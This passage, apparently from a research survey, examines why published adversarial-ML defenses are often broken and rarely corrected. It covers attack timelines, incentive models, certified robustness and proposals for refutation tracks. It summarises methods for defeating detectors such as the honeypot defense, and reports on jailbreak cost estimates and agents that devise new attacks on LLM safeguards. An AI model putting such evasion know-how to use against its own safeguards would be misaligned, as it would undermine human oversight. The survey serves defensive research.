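Attackers can make the failure rate look too high by choosing weak targets, as Carlini did with AI-Guardian, or by not reporting attacks that didn't work. If attackers had tried and failed to break 41 other defenses, in addition to the 41 published breaks, the failure rate among all attacked defenses would be 50%. Athalye's and Tramèr's teams reported on every defense they selected, so any unreported failed attacks would have to come from other attackers, and nobody knows how many there are.

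*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that a surprising vulnerability is easier to publish than a defense, because a claim to withstand attacks is harder to validate and a later attack can overturn it. Journals and conferences have even less reason to publish a failed attack, which neither reveals a weakness nor proves that the defense is sound.

Other incentives keep some successful attacks from being published. Carlini and colleagues note in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers typically don't regard breaking one defense as a contribution, so published attack papers tend to group eight to thirteen defenses around a new kind of failure. Someone who breaks a single minor defense may never write it up. The claim that attacks are easy to publish mostly concerns flaws in systems that people trust, which are news in a way that the failure of another academic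 defense usually isn't.

Much of the record also depends on one researcher, Carlini. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said that papers he had co-written had probably broken more image-classifier defenses than all other papers combined, at least as of the previous year. He attributed this to enjoying the work and getting to the defenses before others did. He also said he had lately spent little time breaking particular defenses, so a year with few published breaks may mean only that he was working on other things.

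### What has lasted

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues still classifies about 44% of images correctly under strong attack, within two points of the 45.8% they claimed in 2017. Few other claims in the field have held up so well for so long. However, adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images by about eight points, and it still misclassifies more than half of images under attack.

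Carlini said in the interview that adversarial training usually leaves 50%, 60% or perhaps 70% accuracy under attack. He pointed out that even at 70%, an attacker who tries four times will probably succeed once. Spam filters and content filters should be judged this way, because one success is often all the attacker wants. Repeated attempts matter less where an attacker gets one chance with one particular picture.

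Certified defenses last for a different reason. A better attack can't overturn a correct proof, so a certified figure fails only if the proof or its implementation contains a mistake. The most widely applicable method, randomized smoothing, classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If that answer comes up with probability at least $p_1$, and the runner-up with probability at most $p_2$, no change with a total size ($\ell_2$ distance) below

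$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

can alter the result. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.1$, the radius is 0.64. Raising $p_1$ to 0.99 and lowering $p_2$ to 0.01 increases it only to 1.16. A much larger radius needs more noise, which makes the pictures harder to classify in the first place.

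The method works with almost any network, but the network has to classify many noisy copies of every picture. Techniques that trace the possible changes through each layer need special training, restrict the network's design, and take time and memory that grow with its size. Certified accuracy is also lower. The classifier in Tramèr's comparison has a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255, while the best adversarially trained network scores 73.71% at twice that budget, but without a proof.

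Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that people read more into certificates than the mathematics supports. A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer won't change within the radius, not that the answer is correct. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would earn a certificate for all of them. An adversarial example can also receive a certificate, so having one doesn't show whether someone has tampered with a picture. And an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search. These criticisms apply to the use of certificates in deployed systems and don't undermine the published figures, which researchers compute on test pictures with known labels.

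Neither method has solved the problem for the models people now use. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports attack success rates of 22% to 100% on six commercial models that accept images. The researchers ran the standard multi-step attack on public models, and the altered images also fooled the commercial ones.

### Calendar time

The gap between a defense's publication and its public break is easy to calculate from dates:

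| Defense | Publication or presentation | Public break | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | May 2016 | 2016 | Under a year |
| Seven ICLR 2018 defenses | Autumn 2017, on the reviewing site | February 2018 | About 3 months |
| Robust sparse Fourier transform | December 2018 | February 2020 | 14 months |
| Error-correcting codes | December 2019 | February 2020 | 2 months |
| Five ICLR 2020 defenses | Spring 2020 | February 2020 | Before the conference |
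| Honeypots, first version | November 2020 | September 2020 | 2 months before the conference |
| AI-Guardian | May 2023 | July 2023 | 2 months |
| Sabre | May 2024 | May 2024 | 2 weeks before the conference |
| Circuit Breakers | 2024 | October 2025 | At least 9 months |

Most of these breaks came within months, and several came before the researchers had presented their work. (Most of the starting dates are conference dates, and some of the papers were public earlier.) But the list can't show a typical time to break, because it includes only broken defenses, and leaving out those that still stand makes breaks look faster than they are. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they count those patients as having survived at least that long. That correction would mislead here because it assumes that the surviving patients faced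 the same risks as the others, and most unbroken defenses have never faced an expert attacker.

The time between a defense's publication and its break depends little on the defense itself and mostly reflects how long it took someone to attack it. In the 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues attacked all thirteen defenses in the same two months, yet the gaps range from 14 months for the Fourier defense to negative for the five at ICLR 2020. The Fourier defense wasn't harder to break. They had expected it to be easy, and it lasted longest because it was the oldest.

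### Working hours

Attackers rarely record how long a break took, and the break of the honeypot defense is the best-documented exception. Shawn Shan and colleagues built this defense by training a hidden trigger into a network, much as AI-Guardian's creators did later. Shan's team expected an attacker's search to drift toward the trigger, so that adversarial examples would produce internal signals like those of pictures carrying it. The detector rejected pictures whose signals closely matched the trigger's.

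They measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random adversarial picture as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. They reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks and 0.76 against the strongest adaptive attack, which they allowed a budget 6.3 times larger.

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, first maximized a weighted sum of two objectives, fooling the classifier and evading the detector. This lowered the detector's AUC to 0.46. Shan's team had tried the same formulation and failed, and Carlini could not explain why his attempt worked. Because a weighted sum tends to overdo one objective at the expense of the other, he then alternated between them. When a picture already fooled the classifier, the attack worked only on evading the detector. Otherwise, it worked on fooling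 the classifier with steps that didn't make the picture easier to detect. The AUC fell to 0.02, and at a setting that falsely rejects 10% of ordinary pictures, the detector caught no adversarial ones. An attacker who doesn't know the signature can estimate it by averaging the signals of adversarial examples made for that purpose.

Carlini took two and a half hours to get from opening the code to the final attack, and he published a recording of every keystroke. He calls this "not an atypical amount of time" and says the attacks in the 2020 study took about as long. The break covers only the first version of the defense. Shan's team added randomness and more layers before the conference, and Carlini didn't test that version.

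At two and a half hours each, breaking the thirteen defenses of 2020 would have taken 33 hours, less than one person's working week. The project took four people two months. The rest of the time presumably went on reading, failed ideas, checking and writing, so a published re-evaluation takes many times longer than the attack itself. Carlini also had Shan's code from the start and had been attacking detectors since 2017, so two and a half hours is an estimate for an expert with working code and a much weaker guide to how long a newcomer would need.

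In the podcast interview, Carlini said that a defense from a leading security conference, evidently Sabre, had taken him "an hour or 2" to break. He called this abnormally easy, then partly retracted that. For image classifiers, he said, he mostly goes through a list of failures he has seen before until one fits. With safeguards against fine-tuning, the old lessons carried over but many of the techniques didn't, and the students he advised had to put in much more work.

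Attacks take little computing time or money. Carlini estimates that an attack of 1,000 steps on a reasonably sized image model takes a minute or two. The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cheapest, broke 13% of the real-world defenses, at roughly $4 per success. These prices are from early 2025, and agents have since done more than apply known attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed new attack algorithms that, against one safeguard model, succeeded on up to 80% of requests not used in the search, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms.

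### Measuring effort systematically

Nobody seems to have measured how long a representative set of published defenses took to break, in hours or in months. The closest attempts, both from 2026, instead measure an automated attacker's effort.

In their test with hidden secrets, Deep and colleagues counted the rounds until a leak scored 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and stopped at 500. After 25 rounds, the highest scores among the defended setups ranged from 0.05 to 0.7, but leaks reached 0.9 in under 300 rounds against every defense that relied on the model. The output filter and a setup with several layers of defense lasted all 500 rounds, so the test gives only a minimum for how many rounds it would take to break them. The counts are comparable because the attacker and stopping rule were the same throughout, though they all come from one small task.

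*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost in dollars of finding a jailbreak that works again and again across one kind of harmful request. Roughly,

$$\text{cost}\approx \text{price per attempt}\times\text{candidates tried}\times\text{attempts per candidate}.$$

The simulated attacker goes through a fixed pool of candidate jailbreaks in order, screens each on a few requests (eight in the published tests), and confirms only the promising ones. A model vulnerable to ten unrelated jailbreaks takes fewer requests to break than a model vulnerable to ten wordings of one idea, because the attacker reaches a working idea sooner.

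A dollar figure avoids an arbitrary query limit and lets readers compare a defense's protection with the value of a successful attack. But the leaderboard rates whole models, not published defenses, and its attacker can use only what is already in the pool. Its estimate is therefore an upper bound, like accuracy under a fixed attack, and someone with a new idea may pay much less.

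## Why weakly tested defenses get written

An expert can often break a published defense in a few hours, so the researchers who proposed it could in principle have found the same attack before publishing. Carlini argued in 2020 that they have little reason to look hard for it. Someone who spends six months building a defense and then breaks it has a negative result, which conferences rarely accept. He doesn't believe that anyone tests badly on purpose. But strong attacks take time to develop, and it is hard for researchers to find that time when no reviewer asks for such attacks and a successful one would leave them without a paper.

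A small calculation shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a team's paper has a chance $a$ of acceptance with the tests it has already run. The team could spend another month on a stronger attack, which has a chance $b$ of breaking the defense and ending the project. If the defense survives, the paper's chance of acceptance rises to $a'$. A team that cares only about publishing gains from the extra month only if

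$$(1-b)\,a' > a.$$

If $b$ is 50%, the better test would have to double the paper's chance of acceptance. If $b$ is 78%, the failure rate among the ICLR 2018 defenses, the test would have to multiply that chance by 4.5, which is impossible if the chance was already above 22%.

The pressure is probably weaker than the formula suggests, because real teams also want to be right, and a team that finds a stronger attack can sometimes publish the same defense with a lower robustness figure. Carlini's account draws on his experience of reading many of these papers and breaking their defenses, but he didn't measure how often teams stop testing for this reason. A survey asking teams how many defenses they had abandoned after breaking them would be much better evidence.

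### Pressure toward broad claims

Researchers could publish modest claims, but Carlini says conferences reject such papers. He notes that defenders can't choose the attack, but choosing a realistic and perhaps narrow threat model is a normal part of computer security. He thinks almost any paper that claims strong results in every threat model is wrong, so reviewers who insist on such claims end up choosing incorrect papers.

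Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, attribute a related pressure to the usual white-box threat model, which leaves the defender no option except to strengthen the model itself. All 31 defenses of this kind in IBM's open-source testing toolbox either filter the input or improve the model. A company running a real service could also watch for suspicious users.

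To show this, they attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with Square Attack, the random search from AutoAttack. Without monitoring, the attack eventually fooled the network on all 100 pictures. With a detector that raised an alarm when recent queries looked nearly identical, it succeeded unnoticed on 13. Mixing the queries with unrelated pictures raised that to 23, and Eykholt and colleagues report almost complete success when the attacker spaced the queries further apart. (The 100 out of 100 looks too high, since the same attack left the network 81% accurate in their ordinary test. The changes may have added up past the budget over repeated rounds.)

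An attacker with a private copy of the model would never set off this detector, so it gives no protection in the white-box setting. It supports only the narrow claim that attackers who have to query a service become slower and easier to notice. Carlini would like conferences to accept limited results like this, although Eykholt and colleagues mention that other researchers have since published an attack on this type of defense too.

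The two accounts seem to conflict on peer review. Carlini thinks conferences accept too many bad defenses, while Eykholt and colleagues think reviewers reject defenses on mere suspicion. They cite two papers that ICLR rejected in 2020. A reviewer called one method "merely a clever version of gradient masking" without showing an attack. A reviewer of the other paper told the team to follow the community's guidelines, including testing with adaptive attacks. The team, which had already done that, asked how to design a better attack but got no answer.

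Both complaints can be true if many reviewers can't tell a good test from a bad one. Some flawed defenses then get accepted, some careful teams get rejected, and a stronger test hardly raises the chance of acceptance. In the formula, $a'$ is then barely larger than $a$, so the extra month is almost never worth it. Two rejections are only anecdotal evidence, though, and Eykholt and colleagues take no position on whether those defenses worked. After the ICLR 2018 results, a reviewer had reasonable grounds to suspect gradient masking in a new defense.

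### Few rewards for checking

Fear of a public break could make up for weak rewards, but public breaks are uncommon. Breaking a single defense rarely counts as a contribution, as Carlini and colleagues noted, and public breaks cover only about 2.5% of the papers they flagged as possible defenses. Even if a public break hurt a team as much as losing three papers, a 2.5% chance of one would mean an average loss of less than a tenth of a paper. The risk is higher for defenses at leading conferences, where attackers usually look.

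To recruit more attackers, Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, promised dinner to anyone who breaks an adversarial example defense from one of the four top security conferences before he posts his own attack. He left out the machine learning conferences because they publish too many defenses. The normal rewards for checking defenses are probably small if a prominent researcher has to offer dinner as an incentive.

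### How honest tests can produce a mostly broken literature

Weak tests can fill a field with broken defenses even if every researcher is honest. As a made-up example, suppose researchers propose 1,000 defenses and 5% of them work. All 50 working defenses pass their authors' tests, and so do 570 (60%) of the 950 that don't work. If conferences publish everything that passes, they publish 620 defenses, and 92% of them are broken.

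In general, if a share $w$ of proposed defenses works and a share $f$ of the others passes anyway, the broken share of published defenses is

$$\frac{(1-w)f}{w+(1-w)f}.$$

| Share of proposals that work | 60% of flawed defenses pass | 10% pass | 1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 66% | 16% |
| 20% | 71% | 29% | 4% |
| 50% | 38% | 9% | 1% |

The same effect occurs in screening for rare diseases, where most positive results are false alarms even when the test is good. If only 5% of proposed defenses work, cutting $f$, the share of flawed defenses that pass testing, from 60% to 10% would still leave about two thirds of published defenses broken. To reduce the broken share to half, tests could let through only about one flawed defense in 19.

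Reformers should therefore be careful about using the failure rate to measure success. In the example, better tests cut the number of broken defenses in print by five sixths, from 570 to 95, but the failure rate falls only from 92% to 66%. The total number of published defenses also falls, from 620 to 145. Readers would benefit, but many researchers would lose a paper and might not welcome the change.

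Punishing dishonesty would change nothing in this example, because every team in it is honest. Publishing negative results might help. With the weaker tests, 380 teams find out that their defense doesn't work and tell nobody, so other teams may waste time on the same ideas. If those teams could read about the failures, a larger share of proposals might work, and the table shows how much that share matters.

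Repeated testing can undo much of the benefit of a stricter test. A team whose defense fails may adjust the design and test it again. If each new version of a flawed defense has an independent 10% chance of passing, a team that tries five has a 41% chance that at least one passes, and the broken share rises back to 89%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, but a team that keeps adjusting a defense against the same attack may learn to stop only that attack.

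Under this model, a high failure rate doesn't prove that researchers test badly. The 78% failure rate from ICLR 2018 would result if 5% of proposals worked and 18% of the flawed ones passed, or if 20% worked and 88% of the flawed ones passed. The tests are fairly good in the first case, where working ideas are rare, and terrible in the second. Choosing between these explanations would require data on defenses that teams abandoned before submission. The model also leaves out partial breaks and the fact that reviewers reject some papers that pass their authors' tests.

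### Hard tests and ordinary breaks

Even researchers with good incentives may test badly because testing is hard. Most of the teams whose defenses Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had tried adaptive attacks, and some had done so carefully. Carlini put this difficulty first in his 2020 list of causes, ahead of incentives and a shortage of qualified reviewers. He thinks people trained in machine learning find it especially hard to learn to think like an attacker.

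Testing is harder for language models. Rando and colleagues compare testing an image classifier with testing a safeguard meant to survive fine-tuning. For the classifier, the tester has to make sure that the gradient with respect to the image leads to adversarial examples. For the safeguard, the tester has to do the same with the model's parameters, which often contain about a thousand times as many numbers as the image, and has more attack settings to get wrong. If difficulty is the main cause of weak testing, better rewards would help mainly by giving teams more time or expert help.

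Carlini doubts that difficulty explains everything. In the slides for his talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) compared the field with symmetric-key cryptography, where two parties share a secret key. He described AES, the standard cipher, as "basically perfect" after less than six years, whereas after more than six years machine learning researchers were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break.

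Comparing adversarial defenses with ciphers is useful but a bit unfair. Cipher designers can choose almost any function that scrambles a message and can be undone with the key, and they can add more rounds of scrambling for extra safety. A defended image classifier has to agree with people about what is in a picture, and nobody can write down exact rules for that. Cryptographers may have done better partly because they had an easier problem. Still, AES shows that a field whose work faces constant attack doesn't have to keep producing designs that fail quickly.

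Breaks are also a normal part of security research, as Carlini accepts, and can be useful. Eykholt and colleagues say AI-Guardian improved after publication because its team worked with the attacker to identify the risks.

A good way to tell whether a defense was poorly tested or just broken by later research is to check whether the necessary attack existed when the defense came out. Some of the attacks on the ICLR 2018 defenses used new techniques, so it is hard to blame every team for missing them. But an existing attack with better settings defeated the ensemble diversity defense, and the flaws in Sabre's test were visible in its own graph, so difficulty is a poor excuse in those two cases. Incentives, inexperience or haste may explain the weak tests, but the published papers don't show which.

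### Prizes, citations and paper counts

The strongest evidence against the incentive account is that some attackers have done very well. Carlini says on his website that his work, mostly attacks on machine learning systems, has won one best paper award at IEEE S&P, two at USENIX Security and three at ICML. One of the ICML awards went to the re-evaluation that broke seven of the ICLR 2018 defenses, so it is hard to argue that the field never rewards people for breaking defenses.

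But that paper found a flaw shared by many defenses and introduced new ways to attack them. Its award is consistent with the narrower claim that breaking a single defense earns little recognition. The award is also weak evidence about the prospects of a student who spends a month breaking one minor defense.

Even attack papers that become successful can be rejected at first. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) recalls that IEEE EuroS&P, a European security conference, rejected the paper that introduced his and Wagner's iterative attack, with reviewers saying it had "limited novelty." Another venue published it, and by 2022 it was the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference, though Carlini calls citations a terrible measure of impact. He credits most of its success to luck and good timing, so a researcher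 deciding whether to check someone else's defense couldn't have counted on a similar result.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers among those cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy, or 1.24 attack papers per defense paper. The ratio of attack to defense papers was 2.10 at security venues and 1.12 at AI venues. At NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, which published most of the defenses in the large re-evaluations, defense papers slightly outnumbered attack papers.

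The paper argues that a few unusual surveys don't explain the imbalance between attack and defense papers, but the overall ratio in its table seems to depend heavily on which surveys are included. If a paper is counted once for each survey that cites it, there are 787 attacks and 563 defenses, a ratio of 1.40. Leaving out a survey of black-box attacks, which cites 172 attacks and only 5 defenses, lowers the ratio to 1.10, and leaving out a survey of certified robustness, which cites 19 attacks and 162 defenses, raises it to 1.92. The gap between security and AI venues is more informative because it shows that a defense may have a better chance of publication at some conferences than at others.

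Eykholt and colleagues counted 21 attacks and 4 defenses among the 2023 papers on this kind of attack at IEEE S&P and USENIX Security. They see this as a sign that reviewers demand near perfection from defenses and much less from attacks. But IEEE S&P reviewers did not hold every defense to that standard, since they accepted AI-Guardian that year despite a graph with impossible figures.

None of these counts separates papers that break published defenses from papers that attack ordinary models. They also leave out rejected papers. If a conference receives ten attack papers for every defense paper, it will publish more attack papers even if its reviewers prefer defenses.

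## What happens to a paper after its defense is broken

Usually nothing happens to the paper. In slides for a talk around 2020, Tramèr counted about 40 defenses that had been publicly broken. One team had retracted its paper before publication, and another had amended its preprint. The other 38 or so papers were unchanged. The count is about six years old and covers only the cases Tramèr knew of. Disputes over the attacks probably explain little of this inaction, since twelve of the thirteen teams in the 2020 study confirmed that the attacks on their defenses worked.

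Researchers can replace a preprint at any time, but a paper in a conference's proceedings is much harder to change. Tamirisa and colleagues replaced their TAR preprint, cutting the defense's claimed resistance from 5,000 fine-tuning steps to hundreds.

### What conferences and publishers allow

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that the largest machine learning conferences generally have no way to attach an erratum to a paper and no equivalent of the journal editors who can correct or retract an article. Organizers can't force a team to withdraw a flawed paper after accepting it, and teams rarely do so voluntarily, even when they admit the mistake.

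Under its current handbook, NeurIPS (2026) lets authors make minor changes for a short period after the conference. The error-correcting codes paper would have needed to lower its main result from 57% to under 5%, which is hardly minor. NeurIPS can also revoke a paper's publication, for example if the research violated the conference's code of ethics or if no author came to present it. Neither applies to a team that ran a weak attack in good faith and presented its paper. NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024) covers falsified results, but it defines falsification as intentional. Its penalties, such as suspension from future conferences, apply to people, and it has no procedure for correcting a paper that is wrong by accident.

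Conferences do consider retraction for some other defects. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that NeurIPS and ICLR both treat invented references as grounds for rejection or retraction. Jessica's *Machine learning research is not serious research* describes an independent analysis that found such references in at least 53 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers, and a disagreement among computer scientists about whether to retract the papers or let their authors correct them. Conferences may be able to act on invented references because they are easy to confirm. But an invented reference often leaves the paper's result intact, unlike a full break of its defense.

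*IEEE's refusal to issue corrections* (2020), a blog post, quotes IEEE's reply to a request for a correction. IEEE, which publishes the Symposium on Security and Privacy, said it had no mechanism for correcting conference papers because the proceedings are a "snapshot" of what the conference distributed and "must remain as is." It would fix a misspelled name in its database, but would edit a published PDF only if the file was unreadable. Authors could correct errors in later work. If that policy still held when Carlini broke AI-Guardian and Sabre, neither team could have corrected its published paper.

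CCS is another leading security conference. Its publisher, ACM, does issue corrections, but only when a paper's authors request them, so someone who breaks a defense can't start the process. The original version stays in place after a correction.

Publishers have good reason to keep the original text, because other researchers have cited it and may need to see exactly what it claimed, but they can still add a notice. USENIX (2020) lists three errata slips next to the proceedings of that year's security conference. *Requesting Corrections* (2025) explains that the ACL Anthology, the online archive of computational linguistics papers, processes revisions, errata and retractions. Conference papers can evidently be corrected if somebody maintains the archive and agrees to handle corrections.

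### Where the correction ends up instead

When a defense is broken, a separate paper usually reports the break, in place of a correction to the original. In 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give a picture and its altered copy similar raw scores. They reported 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defense. A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked it under the same threat model, in which the attacker tries to make the network output a particular wrong label, and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. Someone who reads only the original paper won't learn that the 27.9% figure no longer holds.

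Many readers of a defense paper may never find the work that breaks it. Schaeffer and colleagues compare a well-known 2019 paper on why adversarial examples exist with a critique in *Distill*, a respected but smaller online journal. The critique has about 2% as many citations as the original. This is only one pair of papers, the critique disputes an interpretation rather than breaking a defense, and people can read a critique without citing it. Still, a gap that large suggests that a correction published elsewhere reaches only a small part of the original's audience.

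ICLR lets outsiders comment publicly on submissions under review, which at least puts the criticism next to the paper. But nobody has to check a comment or act on it. Schaeffer used one to argue that an ICLR 2025 submission had deliberately left out contrary evidence. The area chair, who oversees a paper's reviewers, rejected the submission but was overruled, and the conference gave the paper a prominent place in its program. Schaeffer is a party to that dispute, and he warns in his paper that its anecdotes probably have another side.

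Other corrections never leave social media. One researcher found that a team had compared its new training method with a badly tuned competitor, but he never wrote a paper about it because, he said publicly, the field wouldn't value one. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that informal criticism puts both sides at a disadvantage. A team with a sound paper can be harmed by an accusation that no independent expert has checked, while a team with a flawed paper can point to its peer review, dismiss the critic and wait until people lose interest. Diallo and Patras's paper on Sabre had passed peer review, and Carlini announced in a blog post that he had broken the defense.

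### What an uncorrected number does to later work

An inflated figure makes accurately evaluated defenses look worse. Suppose another team had developed a defense that really kept 50% accuracy at the same budget while the error-correcting codes were still credited with their published 57.4%. In a table of published figures, the new defense would appear about 7 points behind the codes, when it was actually at least 45 points ahead. Reviewers who saw only that table might reject it, or its developers might give up on it. Another team might build on the error-correcting codes, which give almost no protection.

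A broken defense does less damage where somebody maintains a shared list of tested results, as the RobustBench team does for image classifiers. But such a list protects only people who consult it, and RobustBench doesn't cover Glaze, TAR or filters against prompt injection.

Researchers also return to ideas after others have broken one version of them. This can repeat a mistake, as with gradient masking, but it can also work. The randomized defenses in the ICLR 2018 study failed, yet randomized smoothing comes with a proof of robustness. Retracting every paper whose defense is broken would therefore discard too much, since the idea, the code and the accuracy on unaltered pictures may still be useful. A notice next to the claimed robustness figure, with the lower figure and a link to the attack, would give readers most of what they need.

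### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to publish this kind of criticism themselves. Their proposal, which NeurIPS published in its 2025 track for position papers, would work roughly as follows:

1. A researcher submits a critique of a published paper, which may be the researcher's own.
2. Reviewers check whether the original team knows about the objections and has had a chance to answer. The team can take part in the review. The critic may not be able to stay anonymous, because the evidence can include public exchanges about the code.
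3. Reviewers judge whether the evidence is sound, whether it concerns a central claim, whether the critique is constructive, and how much it changes what people in the field believe.
4. The conference links an accepted critique to the original paper, much as a journal links an erratum.

They suggest a pilot first. As a precedent, they cite the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, work that had been getting too little attention under the ordinary reviewing criteria.

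Schaeffer and colleagues consider it impractical to prevent flawed papers by reforming peer review. Reviewers are unpaid, and the main reward for excellent work is free conference registration. Conferences can punish careless reviewers by rejecting their own papers, but seldom do. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times as many as it received less than a decade earlier, and the number of qualified reviewers has grown much more slowly. Reviewers also have only a few weeks to assess papers, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that finding and proving a deep flaw usually takes much longer.

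That last reason is weaker for adversarial defenses than for most research. An expert with the code may need only hours to check one, and reviewers could have spotted the impossible values in the AI-Guardian and Sabre graphs without any code. The shortage of qualified people is a better argument. Researchers who enjoy breaking defenses can choose their targets after publication, whereas a conference has to find suitable reviewers for every submission at once. Until someone chooses a particular paper, though, readers have only its own claims to rely on.

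Because the track's reviewers would weigh how influential the criticized paper was, a researcher who broke one obscure defense probably still couldn't publish the result. This is reasonable if few people rely on obscure defenses, but it means the track would do little for the great majority of defenses that nobody has re-evaluated.

Schaeffer and colleagues discuss objections to a dedicated conference track for critiques. One is that conferences already publish important critiques, and the re-evaluation of the ICLR 2018 defenses did win an award. They reply that reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticized, and that some are connected to its creators. Another objection is that the track would invite petty or hostile submissions, perhaps in coordinated campaigns against highly cited researchers. They would rely on strict criteria and a right of reply to prevent this.

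The third objection is that refutations can be wrong too. For example, researchers who attacked an adversarial defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere announced that it was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. A flawed attack, such as one that exceeds the perturbation budget, can make a sound defense look broken. But attacks on image classifiers are usually easy to check, because the attacker can share the altered images, and anyone with the model can measure the changes and see which labels it outputs. This takes much less work than judging whether a defense would withstand attacks nobody has tried.

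A paper must also make a specific claim before anyone can refute it. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Carlini's complaint about InstaHide, a method meant to keep training data private that came second for a Bell Labs prize in 2020. Carlini argued that nobody could write a paper breaking InstaHide because its creators never defined "private". A track for refutations could give authors a reason to stay vague, unless reviewers of the original paper insist on a threat model.

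### The reproducibility challenge at NeurIPS

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is an official track at NeurIPS 2026. The challenge, which Joelle Pineau started at ICLR in 2018, invites researchers to repeat published work and report what they find. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* says this is the first time it has had a dedicated home inside a major machine learning conference. The organizers say that such studies have always been hard to reward because they offer no new method or record score. They welcome failures to reproduce a result as much as confirmations.

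The arrangement is an experiment. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a study must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It then appears in that journal, not in the NeurIPS proceedings, and is presented only at the conference's Sydney site in December. The study must concern papers published since 2025 in leading machine learning venues, which excludes the defenses from the 2018 and 2020 studies, as well as AI-Guardian and Sabre.

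A larger problem is that the results of flawed defenses can often be reproduced exactly. When Tramèr and colleagues reran the original test of the ensemble diversity defense, they got 48% accuracy, as Pang's team had. A study that stopped there would have confirmed the claim. Accuracy fell to 7% only when they ran the same kind of attack with larger steps, for longer, and more than once. The organizers do invite studies that test the limits of a claim, so a re-evaluation with a stronger attack might qualify. But reproducibility has to be the study's central focus, and Schaeffer and colleagues want a separate track partly because a result can be reproducible and still misleading.

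Automated reproduction has the same weakness. *Reproducing ICML 2026* (ICML 2026 Agent Repro, 2026) describes a public project, run from July 15 to August 2, 2026, in which participants used coding agents to test claims in ICML papers and published logs of which ones held up. The first 750 applicants could each receive $20 of computing credit, and an automated judge checked the logs. A project of this size could find many coding errors and missing settings, but it would find that an attack was weak only if someone told the agent to try a stronger one.

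## Code, trained models and whether a defense can be rerun

To try a stronger attack on a published defense, an outside tester needs its code, the trained model checkpoint, the training and test settings, the code for the attack the defense's designers ran, and a stated threat model. If any of these is missing, the tester has to guess part of the setup.

| Missing item | What the tester can't do | Example |
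|---|---|---|
| Defense code | Be sure of attacking the defense its designers meant | Carlini and Wagner rebuilt seven of ten detectors in 2017 and had great trouble training one of them |
| Attack code | Find out why the original attack failed | The code for error-correcting codes showed where rounding destroyed the gradient |
| Checkpoint | Test the exact model behind the published figure | Croce and Hein retrained some models and left other defenses out |
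| Settings | Tell whether a different result comes from the defense or the setup | A new order of training examples was enough to defeat RepNoise in some runs |
| Threat model | Say whether a successful attack counts as a break | According to Carlini, InstaHide's creators never defined "private" |

The checkpoint matters because training involves random choices, so two networks trained with the same code can differ. If a tester has to train a new copy and then breaks it, the original team can reply that the copy was bad.

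Code also seems to help an attacker more than the paper does. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues found that giving AI agents the paper did not help them break image defenses and sometimes made them worse at it. The agents usually got stuck before the paper's description could have helped, but Tramèr and colleagues had already argued that human attackers learn more from a defense's code than from its description.

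### From 612,495 papers to 46

The *AutoAdvExBench* team published its benchmark in March 2025. To build it, the researchers searched almost every paper posted to arXiv, the preprint server, over ten years, and narrowed the collection in steps:

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Download the papers | 612,495 |
| Keep those that a simple text classifier links to adversarial machine learning | Just over 10,000 |
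| Keep those that a language model flags as possible defenses | 1,652 |
| Keep, by hand, clear defenses that have public code and differ from one another | 211 |
| Keep those that run after a few hours of work | 46 |

In the last step, only 22% of the selected defenses ran, even though some of the original teams helped Carlini and colleagues. This result is more informative than the drop from 1,652 to 211, which doesn't show how many teams publish code because the same step also removed near-copies and papers that were not defenses.

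Most of the failures occurred because the code needed outdated libraries, such as version 0.11 of TensorFlow, a machine learning toolkit, or came without instructions for installing other software or training a new model. Carlini and colleagues stress that they are not calling these papers wrong, since in many cases they couldn't set up the right software. When a defense won't run, other researchers can't easily check whether it works.

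Even code that runs may not reproduce a defense correctly. The results include a copy of a defense called DISCO that was 8.9% accurate with no attack, so the copy was plainly not working as intended.

### How agents coped with real code

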